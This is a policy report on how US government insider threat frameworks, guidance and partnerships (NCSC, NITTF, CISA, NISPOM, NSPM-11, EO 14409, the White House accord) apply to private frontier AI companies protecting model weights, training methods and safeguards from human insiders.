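# Government Insider Threat Frameworks for Private AI Companies

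## Where the government model came from and what an AI company has to protect

An insider is a person with trusted access to an organization's premises, systems or information. An insider threat program is the staff, rules and tools an organization uses to deter, detect and respond to harm by insiders. The United States government has required such programs in its own agencies since 2011 and in companies that hold its classified information since 2016. It now also offers guidance and some practical help to ordinary commercial firms, including those that build the most capable AI systems. The federal requirement applies only to organizations with classified information, so an AI company that holds none can choose whether to adopt the model.

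The government model covers much more than spying. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), an office under the Director of National Intelligence, publishes most of the guidance. It considers any trusted person who may use authorized access to do harm, intentionally or not, a threat. NCSC's *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities*, a guide for operators of services such as power grids and hospitals, lists economic espionage, sabotage, workplace violence, fraud and carelessness. Leaks, meaning unauthorized disclosures of protected information, also belong on the list, and they prompted the whole effort. An engineer who sells files to a foreign intelligence service is therefore an insider case, and so is a tired researcher who leaves a storage folder open to the internet, though an organization would handle the two differently.

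NCSC treats insider threat work as a separate discipline from security, cybersecurity and counterintelligence. Program staff look for unusual behavior, find out what caused it and bring in the right person to act, such as a manager or human resources officer. NCSC reasons that in most documented cases the person became a threat over time and behaved in worrying ways before doing anything harmful. That is probably right as far as it goes, but the documented cases include only people who were discovered. They would not include a careful recruit of a foreign intelligence service who never behaved oddly, and an AI company has more reason than most employers to worry about that person.

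### From WikiLeaks to the contractors

In 2010 the website WikiLeaks began publishing hundreds of thousands of US military reports and diplomatic cables. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst serving in Iraq, had copied them from classified networks she was authorized to use for her job, so defenses meant to keep outsiders off those networks could not stop her.

President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which required agencies with access to classified information to set up insider threat programs. The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), led jointly by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to help them do so. Route Fifty reported in *Obama issues 'WikiLeaks Order' to protect classified nets* (2011) that the security policies under the order would bind every agency and everyone who handled classified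 information, including contractors' staff.

A White House fact sheet lists the insider threat program third among several measures, after limits on who may copy data to removable media and stronger checks on who is logging on to classified systems, and before access control. An AI company copying the model should probably keep the other measures in mind. The government responded to the Manning leak by reducing the number of people who could carry data out, as well as by watching people.

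In November 2012 the president issued a national insider threat policy and minimum standards for every federal program. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) lists 26 required elements, ranging from naming a responsible official to monitoring classified networks. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large number of the agency's secrets. Within weeks the White House sent agencies a further memorandum on complying with the policy.

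Until May 2016, the policy reached contractors' cleared staff through the agencies they served. That month, a change to the NISPOM, the rulebook for companies that hold classified information, required each cleared contractor to run its own insider threat program, consistent with the order and the 2012 policy. (The NISPOM is now a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117.) Four bodies may set up industrial security programs under these rules: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Director of National Intelligence. A cleared contractor therefore answers to one of them as well as to the agency that buys its work.

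Agencies use the model for more than the law behind it covers. The task force writes that they can apply the same practices to sensitive unclassified information. According to NCSC, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security use the model for problems ranging from unauthorized disclosures to suicides. A commercial firm can therefore borrow the model, but it will not have the legal authority that agencies have over people with clearances.

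### Who does what, and who runs the task force now

The NITTF develops policy, trains program staff, gives agencies technical advice and independently assesses whether their programs meet the minimum standards. Its 2024 guide draws on assessments of more than 97 departments and agencies. Those assessments are for the executive branch, so an AI company should not expect the task force to assess its program.

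NCSC has a wider job, which includes writing the national counterintelligence strategy, setting security policy across the executive branch and warning companies and universities about foreign intelligence services. The Director of National Intelligence created it in November 2014 by merging the national counterintelligence office with two security offices and the NITTF, according to Tom Griffin's history of the center.

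A company with classified contracts usually deals day to day with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which investigates the backgrounds of people who need clearances and inspects the contractors that employ them. The agency also contains the Defense Department's center for analyzing insider threat cases and a training school. A joint team from the center and the school won an intelligence community prize, as Joyce (2025) reported in *DITMAC and CDSE Win 2025 Intelligence Community Training and Education Award*.

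A company with no classified work is more likely to deal with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that advises private operators. In January 2026, CISA published guidance on assembling an insider threat team from several departments. *Insider Threats*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes the guidance as relevant well beyond critical infrastructure. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates crimes, so it handles cases where an employee seems to be stealing trade secrets for a foreign government.

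Who runs the NITTF today is hard to establish. Formally, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence have led it since 2011. In practice, the FBI has stood in for the Attorney General and NCSC for the director. NCSC's *Insider Threat*, a web page saved in December 2020, describes the FBI and NCSC as co-leaders. The task force's own page, *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) Mission*, is now in an archive of the website of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It lists a training schedule for 2026, so it must have been moved there recently.

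On the new site, NCSC's home page mentions strengthening "insider risk programs" but does not name the task force. The work continues, though. NCSC's *Resources* page still has the task force's guides, and its *Training* page offers a 2026 course for the staff of insider threat offices. The best evidence on the leadership is a job notice for the head of NCSC's Security Directorate, whose duties include representing the intelligence director as co-chair of the NITTF. The notice is undated, but its questions about the president's executive orders and applicants' use of language models suggest 2025 or later. The task force probably survives as a function inside NCSC, run from that directorate, with the Justice Department or the FBI as the other co-chair, though current public evidence for the other co-chair is thin.

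NCSC still exists after a year in which its future was uncertain. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported in September that ODNI was considering a plan that could shrink or close the center. A Senate bill would have moved it to the FBI, and the House version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* would have set up a new National Counterintelligence Center. The final law, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), includes neither change, but Congress closed a sister center for counterproliferation and biosecurity and asked for a target size for the whole of ODNI.

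As of late 2026, ODNI's *Leadership* page lists George Street as NCSC's director, under Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August. In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed a bill that would have NCSC share threat information more widely with state and local governments, which suggests that the committee's members expect the center to last.

The FBI's position looks weaker. Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, reported for NPR that the bureau had cut deeply into its counterintelligence squads as its leadership shifted its focus to violent crime and immigration. A company can keep using published guidance whatever happens to the offices that wrote it, but it should be more careful about a plan that depends on a quick response from a federal investigator.

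### What an AI company holds

Congress has come close to officially describing what needs protecting. In the same defense act, it told the NSA to write security guidance for defending AI from theft by hostile states. The NSA must look for weaknesses that expose AI to theft or sabotage, and for parts of the supply chain and development process that would help a rival state make progress if it got access to them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, also offers help to willing companies. At a frontier company, the assets that fit Congress's description differ greatly in how an insider could take or damage them.

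Model weights are the obvious asset to protect. They are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying for the research or computing that produced it. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove its refusals, and the company cannot recall it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or transfers over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. Stealing weights does at least involve moving a large file, and a company can restrict and log such transfers.

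Training methods can't be protected in the same way. They include the choice and mixture of data, the design of the model, the order of the training stages and the long record of things that did not work. Some of this is in code and documents, but a researcher can remember the most valuable part and pass it on in a conversation that no monitoring tool will record. Knowing that a rival's approach succeeded, or that an expensive one failed, may save another laboratory months.

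The company also has to protect models it has trained but not released. These may be more capable than anything on the market, and employees may be using them before the public safeguards are in place. An insider with access to a model that is good at finding software flaws can use it to find some without stealing the model. Sabotage doesn't require copying a model either. A person who can alter training data, or switch off the filters and monitors around a model, can change how it behaves for everyone who uses it, and the company may not notice for a long time.

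The number of people an insider threat program needs to focus on depends on what the company is protecting. An imaginary AI company, the example lab, has 3,000 staff, of whom 150 can move model weights or switch off safeguards. To prevent theft of weights and the crudest sabotage, the company can concentrate on those 150. Protecting training methods involves far more people, because many of the other 2,850 read research results every day as part of their work. A program that covered only the 150 would leave the methods almost unguarded, while one that treated all 3,000 alike would direct most of its effort at people who could not take the weights.

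### Why a company is not an agency

Nearly every part of an agency's insider threat program depends on classification. Staff accept investigation and monitoring as a condition of their clearances, which the agency can withdraw, and their duty to keep secrets lasts for life. Model weights are not classified, so an AI company protects them with employment contracts, trade secret law and its own technical controls. In California, where many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, the law makes most non-compete agreements void, so an engineer can resign and immediately join a competitor, using there anything that counts as general skill.

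Some AI companies do support classified work. Intelligence agencies run publicly available models on classified systems often enough that Congress added a section on the practice to the defense act. A company that supports this work may need cleared staff and, as a result, a program under the NISPOM. That program is meant to protect the government's information, so compliance is weak evidence that the weights on the company's own computers are safe.

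Agencies and AI companies also differ in how they share information, and this may be the most awkward difference. Agencies hold classified material on separate networks and release it to people who need it for a particular task. AI research has tended to be more open, with shared code, widely readable experiment logs and staff who change projects at short notice. Practice varies between companies, and they publish little about it. Openness helps researchers avoid repeating failures, because they can see why a colleague's training run failed. Restricting access makes leaks less likely, but it also slows the research that produces the secrets worth protecting. Openness also makes warning signs harder to recognize. Copying very large files or reading far outside one's own project would stand out in an agency, but either may be routine in an AI laboratory.

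The last difference is the staff. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold security clearances, so the government's vetting is designed for a workforce of citizens with records in the United States. Frontier laboratories recruit researchers from all over the world, many of them from China and other countries whose intelligence services most want what the laboratories have. NCSC warns that such services gather data on American workforces to find vulnerable employees. A researcher with parents abroad may face pressure regardless of their loyalty.

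The government tends to exclude people in such cases. The bill that the House Intelligence Committee passed in July 2026 would cut off intelligence funding to the national laboratories unless they refuse entry to anyone from a country of concern, such as China, Russia or Iran. An AI company that adopted the same rule would lose some of the people who build its models, and some of them would presumably build models for a competitor instead, or for the state the rule was meant to keep out.

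## What the government offers and what a company can obtain

Any AI company can download the government's insider threat guides for free. Getting an agency to share intelligence or help check employees is harder. A company gets routine government background investigations only if it takes on classified work, which comes with binding duties.

### Guides, a questionnaire and courses

NCSC published its guidelines for critical infrastructure in 2021 and reissued them in 2024. It wrote them for 16 designated sectors, such as energy, finance and health care, but companies outside those sectors can use them too. NCSC describes the task force's model as suitable for organizations of every type and size, and cites its use in agencies ranging from sophisticated intelligence services to small regulators. Those examples suggest that a small organization can run such a program, but they are weaker evidence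 that a research company can, because all of them are government agencies.

Federal insider threat programs must have access to counterintelligence information, meaning what the government knows about foreign spies and their targets. NCSC accepts that most companies probably can't run a formal counterintelligence program, and asks them instead to include whatever they can learn about foreign threats in their risk planning. A company that relies on the NCSC guidelines alone therefore copies the structure of a federal program without getting the intelligence that federal programs use. This is probably the biggest gap in the free material for an AI company worried about a careful insider recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

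CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* is meant for a wider readership, including local governments and nonprofits as well as companies. It uses case studies to explain how to define, detect, assess and manage a threat. CISA revised the guide on September 9, 2026, but copies of the earlier edition are still online, so a company should check which edition it has. A company with no program could reasonably start with CISA's January 2026 sheet on threat management teams.

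CISA also offers a self-assessment questionnaire that helps a company find gaps in its insider threat program. Nobody outside the company checks the answers. DCSA's training school offers free online insider threat courses. Anyone can take the basic awareness course, but some of the more advanced ones require an account intended for government staff and cleared contractors.

Using these resources mainly takes staff time. If all 3,000 employees of the example lab took an hour-long awareness course, the lab would spend 3,000 working hours, or about a year and a half of one person's time, which is little for a company of its size. A small team could read the guides in a week.

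A company can use the guides without telling the government anything, but it gets no information specific to its own situation in return. It won't learn whether a foreign service is trying to recruit its engineers or whether a job candidate appears in intelligence records, and it won't get an official opinion on its program.

### Direct help for "willing" companies

The White House offered more in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), dated June 5, 2026. Section 4(c) tells the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. (The administration calls the Secretary of Defense the Secretary of War.) They had 120 days, which ran out on October 3. The partnerships may include:

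- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- "assisting with personnel vetting"
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber protection for data centers
- technical support like the support that defense contractors receive.

The government has not promised any of this to a particular company. The memorandum makes everything subject to available funds and gives no one a right they can enforce in court. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also presents the partnerships as an offer. The only stated conditions are that a company is willing and has technology advanced enough to be worth protecting. The example lab would presumably qualify, but a firm that adapts other companies' models might not.

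The only threat named in section 4(c) is "malicious distillation", in which an outsider trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Vetting employees does little to stop that. A company that mainly wants help with insider threats may find that the agencies are more interested in outsiders.

Government help for AI companies might resemble what defense contractors already get. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, reports that the NSA's AI Security Center shares threat intelligence with contractors and tests their networks for weaknesses, at no cost. The Defense Department also gives them free malware analysis and forensic help after an attack. If the new partnerships follow this pattern, an AI company would pay the government nothing, but its security staff would need to spend time working with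 the agencies.

The government has no similar ready-made service for vetting company staff. Mitch and colleagues conclude that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would need new legal authority to investigate company staff who are not being processed for clearances, and a presidential memorandum cannot grant authority that the law does not already give.

### What has happened since the deadline

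Most of what the agencies have announced since June concerns models and software. On October 4, the day after the deadline, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and others. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that the new body did not include CISA, which usually advises private operators.

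Later in October the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on preparing for and managing AI-related incidents. The advice came from the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, apparently the AI Security Center under a new name. Under section 4(c), the NSA director and the other officials are to work through this center, and the advice suggests that it is active.

There is much less public evidence of a vetting scheme for AI company staff. Agencies could have set one up without announcing it, because the memorandum also calls for a classified annex and intelligence agencies do not usually disclose which companies they help. An AI company should ask the NSA's center which items on the list are open to it now and what legal authority covers each, and get the answer in writing before building a hiring process around government checks.

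### What a partner would give in return

The memorandum lists what the government may provide but not what it expects in return. Threat intelligence generally works better if the company reports what it sees on its own networks. A red-team exercise would show government testers where the company is weak. Mitch and colleagues expect some companies to hesitate because they have intellectual property and customer data to protect and may fear that the findings will bring more official scrutiny. They suggest starting with an exercise in which the company's own defenders watch the testers work, which seems sensible.

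A company that also sells to the government has another reason for caution. The same memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly violate its policies, such as the rule that no company may be able to disable an AI system the military relies on. In some cases, the officials offering help are the same ones who would have to end the contracts. A company can still take part, but its lawyers should agree with the agencies in advance on how the agencies may use what they learn.

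Some interviewees complained to Mitch and colleagues that government threat information was sometimes irrelevant and that too many agencies wanted to be the point of contact. One industry expert wanted fewer technical details, which companies can often find for themselves, and more assessments of who is targeting them and how seriously. The researchers held only 17 interviews and spoke to few current employees of AI companies, so the complaints are evidence of a real problem, but they don't show how common it is. The Super Intelligence Force might reduce the number of contacts or add another.

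A partnership doesn't by itself let anyone at the company read classified intelligence. To receive it, the company needs some cleared staff, or the government has to remove the sensitive parts and share the rest. Homeland Security has sponsored clearances for some security staff at infrastructure firms. These clearances let them attend classified briefings but don't help vet the company's researchers. Mitch and colleagues report that Anthropic has asked the government to speed up clearances for people in the AI industry.

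### What a cleared contractor must do and what it gets

To obtain a facility clearance, the approval to hold classified information, a company needs an agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for work that requires classified access. DCSA then examines the company's ownership, its senior managers and any foreign influence over it. An AI company with large foreign investors may have to limit their influence before DCSA will grant the clearance.

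The government charges no fee for the clearance and pays to investigate the employees who need their own. The company pays for a security officer, a senior official to run the insider threat program, training, record-keeping and, if it stores classified material, secure rooms. According to Mitch and colleagues, these rules keep many businesses out of federal work, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees. The example lab could probably afford to comply.

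Limited coverage may be a bigger problem than the cost. A contractor may request only the clearances its classified work requires, so the example lab could not simply request them for all 150 people who can move model weights or switch off safeguards. Suppose 40 of its staff work on a classified contract and ten of them are among the 150. The government would then have investigated one in fifteen of the people the lab most needs to worry about. The others might include foreign nationals who could not hold a clearance.

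The government exchanges much more information with cleared contractors than with companies under the other arrangements. A contractor reports its security procedures, suspicious contacts and adverse information about cleared employees to DCSA, and must report suspected espionage or sabotage to the FBI. In return, the government inspects the contractor, gives it threat information and decides whether each person it puts forward is eligible for a clearance. DCSA also enrolls cleared employees in continuous vetting, which consists of automated checks after the initial investigation. But the employer does not see the investigators' file, and may learn that someone has lost eligibility without learning why.

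The government can enforce these duties by withdrawing a company's facility clearance, which ends its classified work, and a person who deliberately mishandles classified information can go to prison. But Mitch and colleagues point out that a firm that does not depend on government contracts can give them up. An AI company that earns most of its money from consumers and businesses might do so if the rules became too burdensome, and its model weights would remain just as attractive to thieves.

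### Executive Order 14409 and insider risk

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed three days before NSPM-11, mentions insider risk once. A quick reader could mistake that mention for a new duty on AI companies.

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA director decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The insider-risk requirement therefore applies to the people who handle the model for the government. The order does not address how the developer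 should vet or monitor its own employees.

This condition matters because an agency that held early versions of every leading company's models would be an exceptionally valuable target for spies, and the NSA has already lost secrets to Snowden. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA had a major role in the new voluntary testing program.

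A company that joins should use the condition when it negotiates. It can ask which officials and contractors will have access, whether the agency's insider threat program covers the systems they use, and how soon the agency would tell the company about a leak. The order sets no similar condition for the trusted partners who get the model afterward, so the company will have to write one into its contracts with them.

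The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models before release. It doesn't require companies to run insider threat programs, though a future law could.

### Whether the White House accord reaches insiders

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president that does ask the companies to act. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

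*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies have now agreed to do. By December 31, each will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

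None of these commitments mentions insiders, and a company could probably meet all of them without an insider threat program. Leaving insiders out of the standards would still be odd, because technical safety controls, such as a filter that stops a model from helping with a cyberattack, depend on rules about who can turn them off. An auditor who tested the example lab's filters without asking about the 150 people with high-level access would miss an obvious way around them.

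The companies can fix this themselves, since they are now writing internal standards and choosing auditors. At a minimum, they should have the auditor check who can disable each control, whether one person can do it alone, and whether someone else would notice. These checks would cover sabotage of safeguards fairly well but do much less to stop theft of training methods, which has little to do with model safety as the accord uses the term.

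Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which agreed on the dates with the companies. Clayton also oversees NCSC and could ask the companies to use its insider threat guidance.

### Britain's advice to companies

Britain also relies on advice for companies without classified work. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, publishes a framework for managing insider risk that any company can use free of charge. It covers leadership, risk assessment, pre-employment screening, ongoing checks, monitoring, investigations and security culture. Its substance is similar to that of the NCSC guidelines, but it reads more like advice on employing people, from hiring to departure, than an adaptation of a program for agencies. An AI company may find that easier to apply. The NPSA has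 also produced security advice for young technology companies, which are unlikely to have a security department. In Britain, as in the US, a company normally needs a government sponsor before the state will vet its staff. A US company with a London office could use the NPSA framework in both countries, but it would need separate legal advice on screening and monitoring in each.

### Should the government require a program?

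The administration prefers cooperation to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them when the accord came out. Two days later, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). However, Senators Cantwell and Rounds called for mandatory federal standards and independent tests in a letter described in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). Their letter is mainly about testing models, so insider threat programs might remain voluntary even if the senators got their way.

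The RAND study offers the best evidence on what a mandate might change. Mitch and colleagues compared security rules across several American industries, including electricity, nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards, to learn what gets private firms to follow a common standard.

Electricity companies tried the voluntary approach for decades. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry set up a body to promote reliability, but some companies did not fully follow its standards and it could not enforce them. A larger blackout followed in 2003. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, partly because the body itself had asked for that power.

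Other industries had rules but let companies assess their own compliance. The health department at first relied mainly on hospitals, insurers and similar organizations to assess how well they protected patient records. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and auditors found in 2019 that some did not even use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment. These cases suggest that a good result on CISA's questionnaire, which an AI company fills in itself, may also be unreliable.

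Mandates have also failed. The health department's investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. Homeland Security went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and then its legal authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023. Experts also told the RAND team that detailed rules encourage companies to complete a checklist and assume they are secure. NCSC similarly warns about security programs that exist in name only.

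Mitch and colleagues rate four approaches on security and compliance. Government-enforced standards rate highest on both, and self-regulation with government help rates lowest. The researchers judge that enforced standards would also burden companies most. These ratings are informed judgments, because the researchers found too little public data to say which approach produces the best security in practice. Their cases show that companies are more likely to follow a rule when someone checks, but not that checking prevents theft by insiders.

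Insider programs are also harder to check than most of the safeguards in those cases. An auditor can establish in an afternoon whether a company uses multifactor authentication. An auditor can also confirm that an insider threat team exists and meets every month, but will find it much harder to judge whether the team would notice a patient spy. Under a detailed mandate, auditors could easily end up checking only that the team holds its meetings.

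The case for some compulsion is still fairly strong. A company loses money if someone steals its weights, so it already has a reason to protect them. But others bear some of the harm if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks, and the company competes with others that may be spending less on security. Free guidance does not change either fact. The case against a detailed mandate is that nobody yet knows which personnel rules work in an AI laboratory. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures for protecting model weights with existing security standards and found that several important ones, including vetting investors, had no explicit standard. Officials writing rules in a hurry might fill such gaps with practices they know from classified work, such as excluding foreign nationals.

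A narrow mandate would probably be better than either a long rulebook or guidance alone. It could require the largest developers to have an insider threat program, let an outside assessor test who can copy weights or disable safeguards, and report serious incidents to one agency. Companies would still decide how to hire and supervise people. Some of the regimes in the RAND study already work roughly this way, with strict rules on access to systems and more freedom in how to handle insider threats. Until Congress enacts a mandate like this, a company can get much of the benefit by paying for the outside assessment itself.

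Most AI companies will need to combine several of these arrangements, depending on the work they do:

| Company's situation | What to use | Cost to the company | Information it gives the government | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no program and no classified work | NCSC and CISA guides, DCSA's open courses | Staff time | None | Intelligence about its own staff or attackers, and any outside check |
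| It builds frontier models and wants government help | A section 4(c) partnership, starting with the NSA's center | Staff time and legal advice; probably no fee | Whatever the parties agree, perhaps including network weaknesses | Any right to help, and any assurance that vetting is available |
| It has a sponsor for classified work | A facility clearance and the program that the NISPOM requires | Security staff, training and perhaps secure rooms | Security procedures, suspicious contacts and adverse information on cleared staff | Government vetting for everyone outside the classified work |
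| It shows unreleased models to agencies | The framework under Executive Order 14409 | Staff time and negotiation | Access to the model | Any help with its own employees |
| It signed the White House accord | Its external auditor, with insider access added to the audit | The auditor's fee | Probably little beyond its public commitments | Good protection for training methods |
| It has staff in Britain | The NPSA framework alongside the US guides | Staff time and local legal advice | None | State vetting, unless it has a British government sponsor |

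## Setting up a program inside a research company

A federal agency usually begins by forming a working group, which then lists the agency's critical assets. An AI company should probably make the list first, because the assets determine who belongs in the group. The example lab could complete the first steps in a few months, mostly with people it already employs.

### The first steps

NCSC advises organizations to identify their "crown jewels", the things whose theft or destruction could ruin them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) used the same phrase for weights. Training methods are harder to list. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company may not be able to rely on guarding a few crown jewels. It recommends dividing up knowledge of the methods so that fewer people have all of it.

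For each asset, the lab should record who can read, copy or change it. The list of assets should include unreleased models, which insiders could use for large cyberattacks or weapons development, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). It should also include internal AI search tools, because they can extract useful intelligence from documents nobody would have thought to protect. In October 2026, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports an allegation in a court filing that he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

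Next, the lab needs one responsible executive. The National Insider Threat Task Force wants this person to have direct access to the head of the organization and enough rank to negotiate as an equal with the departments that hold the data. It considers a security or counterintelligence executive a "natural fit", but NCSC warns that leaders and staff will always see a program under security as a security program. The lab's chief operating officer is probably a better choice than its head of security, who can still supply the investigators. The head of research infrastructure would be a poor choice because many of the 150 people who can move weights or switch off safeguards probably work for that person.

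The head of the lab's program should also be able to bypass the chief executive and go straight to a board committee. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, describes how Jensen Huang lost his position as head of the chip company Nvidia after admitting to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Nvidia's board does not think the affair exposed company secrets, and China has denied any espionage. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told *Fortune* that by the time security staff raise concerns, an executive may be too emotionally involved to listen.

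The task force suggests drawing the working group from security, counterintelligence, IT, human resources (HR), law enforcement and legal staff, along with privacy and whistleblower officials. A lab should add a researcher, because someone who has never trained a model can't easily tell whether a colleague reading 200 old experiment logs is stealing them or looking for a bug. The lab might start with five full-time staff: a manager, two analysts, an investigator and an engineer who knows the research systems. HR, legal and research could each lend someone part-time.

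The team then has to decide which records to combine. The National Insider Threat Task Force lists many that agencies may find useful, including polygraph reports, payroll garnishments, mental health records and equal opportunity complaints. The lab has weaker legal authority than an agency and should collect far fewer. Job titles, access permissions, door records, logs of access to weights and resignation dates would be enough to start with. The lab should leave out medical records and discrimination complaints, even if it could legally include them, because people may stop asking for help if they think doing so will count against them.

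Finally, the lab should write down the program's limits before it opens its first case. The document should specify which records the team may see, who approves exceptions, when the team deletes irrelevant material, and which decisions, such as dismissing an employee, belong to someone else. It should also protect whistleblowers. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI employees took their worries about security to the company's leaders and board, and a program should not treat raising such concerns as a warning sign. The task force suggests telling staff that a program monitors unusual behavior, not people. An employee named in an alert is unlikely to see the difference, so publishing the program's limits would probably build more trust.

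### The 26 minimum standards

An AI company can copy most of the 2012 standards, which cover leadership (1–7), training for program staff (8–12), training for everyone else (13–15), access to information (16–19), monitoring (20–23), and analysis and response (24–26).

| | What an agency must do | What an AI company should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have a senior official manage the program and recommend its resources | Copy: choose an executive who can reach the chief executive and the board |
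| 2 | Adopt a policy, approved by the agency head | Copy: let every employee read it |
| 3 | Write an implementation plan and report on progress every year | Copy: send the report to the board as well |
| 4 | Consult lawyers and civil liberties and privacy officials | Copy: include employment lawyers for each country with an office |
| 5 | Restrict and oversee access to the program's records | Copy: keep ordinary IT administrators out too |
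| 6 | Set rules for retaining records | Replace the federal archive schedule with the company's own deletion dates |
| 7 | Let cleared officials from outside the program review it | Replace them with internal auditors or an outside firm |
| 8 | Train program staff in counterintelligence and security | Copy: add a course on how the company trains and stores models |
| 9 | Train them in response procedures | Copy: practice on a case involving a researcher |
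| 10 | Train them in the laws on collecting and using records | Replace federal records law with employment and data protection law |
| 11 | Train them in civil liberties and privacy rules | Replace the rules for government with those that bind private employers |
| 12 | Train them in when to refer a case, including the duty to tell the FBI about suspected leaks of classified information to a foreign power | Replace the duty with a written rule on when to call the FBI |
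| 13 | Give cleared employees awareness training within 30 days and then every year | Copy: train all staff, using examples from AI research |
| 14 | Verify that they have completed it | Copy: follow up with teams that fall behind |
| 15 | Run an internal website with guidance and a secure way to report concerns | Copy: let only program staff read the reports |
| 16 | Direct other departments to share relevant information | Copy: use a much shorter list of records |
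| 17 | Set a procedure for requesting especially sensitive records | Copy: have a lawyer approve each request |
| 18 | Tell departments what they should refer to the program | Copy: include research managers and the teams that run computing clusters |
| 19 | Get government intelligence on foreign adversaries | Replace it with commercial reports, other companies' warnings and any help the government offers |
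| 20 | Monitor user activity on all classified networks | Replace classified networks with the systems that hold weights, safeguards and training code |
| 21 | Protect monitoring methods and results | Copy: have someone outside the team check who looks at them |
| 22 | Have cleared employees sign an agreement that accepts monitoring | Copy: adapt it to local law |
| 23 | Display monitoring notices on networks | Copy: say plainly what the company records |
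| 24 | Build the ability to combine, analyze and respond to information | Copy: begin with a regular meeting |
| 25 | Set response procedures and manage responses centrally | Copy: leave discipline to HR |
| 26 | Document every case and resolve it promptly | Copy: record when a suspicion proved false |

A company can copy 19 of the standards with small changes and needs to replace seven. The seven include foreign intelligence and the choice of systems to monitor, which matter most against a spy. The leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports second in importance among the priorities they considered.

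The lab can meet the standards in stages. The task force allows agencies that are short of money to decide which standards to fund first, if senior leaders approve the remaining risk. The lab could start with the policy, the reporting channel and access to logs for the 150, and record what it has postponed.

### The version for cleared contractors

A contractor with classified work has less choice. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026), numbered 2026-01 and dated May 20, summarizes the requirements. The letter does not have the force of law, but the NISPOM, which it explains, does. A contractor must:

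- maintain a written insider threat plan, for which DCSA provides a sample
- appoint in writing a senior official who is an employee and a US citizen and holds a clearance at the level of the company's own
- give program staff one-time training that covers protecting assets, responding to cases, checking records and privacy
- train cleared employees before they get access to classified information and every year after that
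- report adverse information about cleared employees
- include the program in a yearly self-inspection, which DCSA supplements with its own assessment.

A company without classified work can copy the written plan, the training and the yearly inspection almost unchanged. It can drop the citizenship and clearance rules for its senior official, who will not handle classified information, and choose the best person regardless of nationality. If the government later offers classified briefings, a cleared colleague can attend. The company has to replace DCSA, so its own insider threat team would receive adverse information and an outside assessor could do the inspecting.

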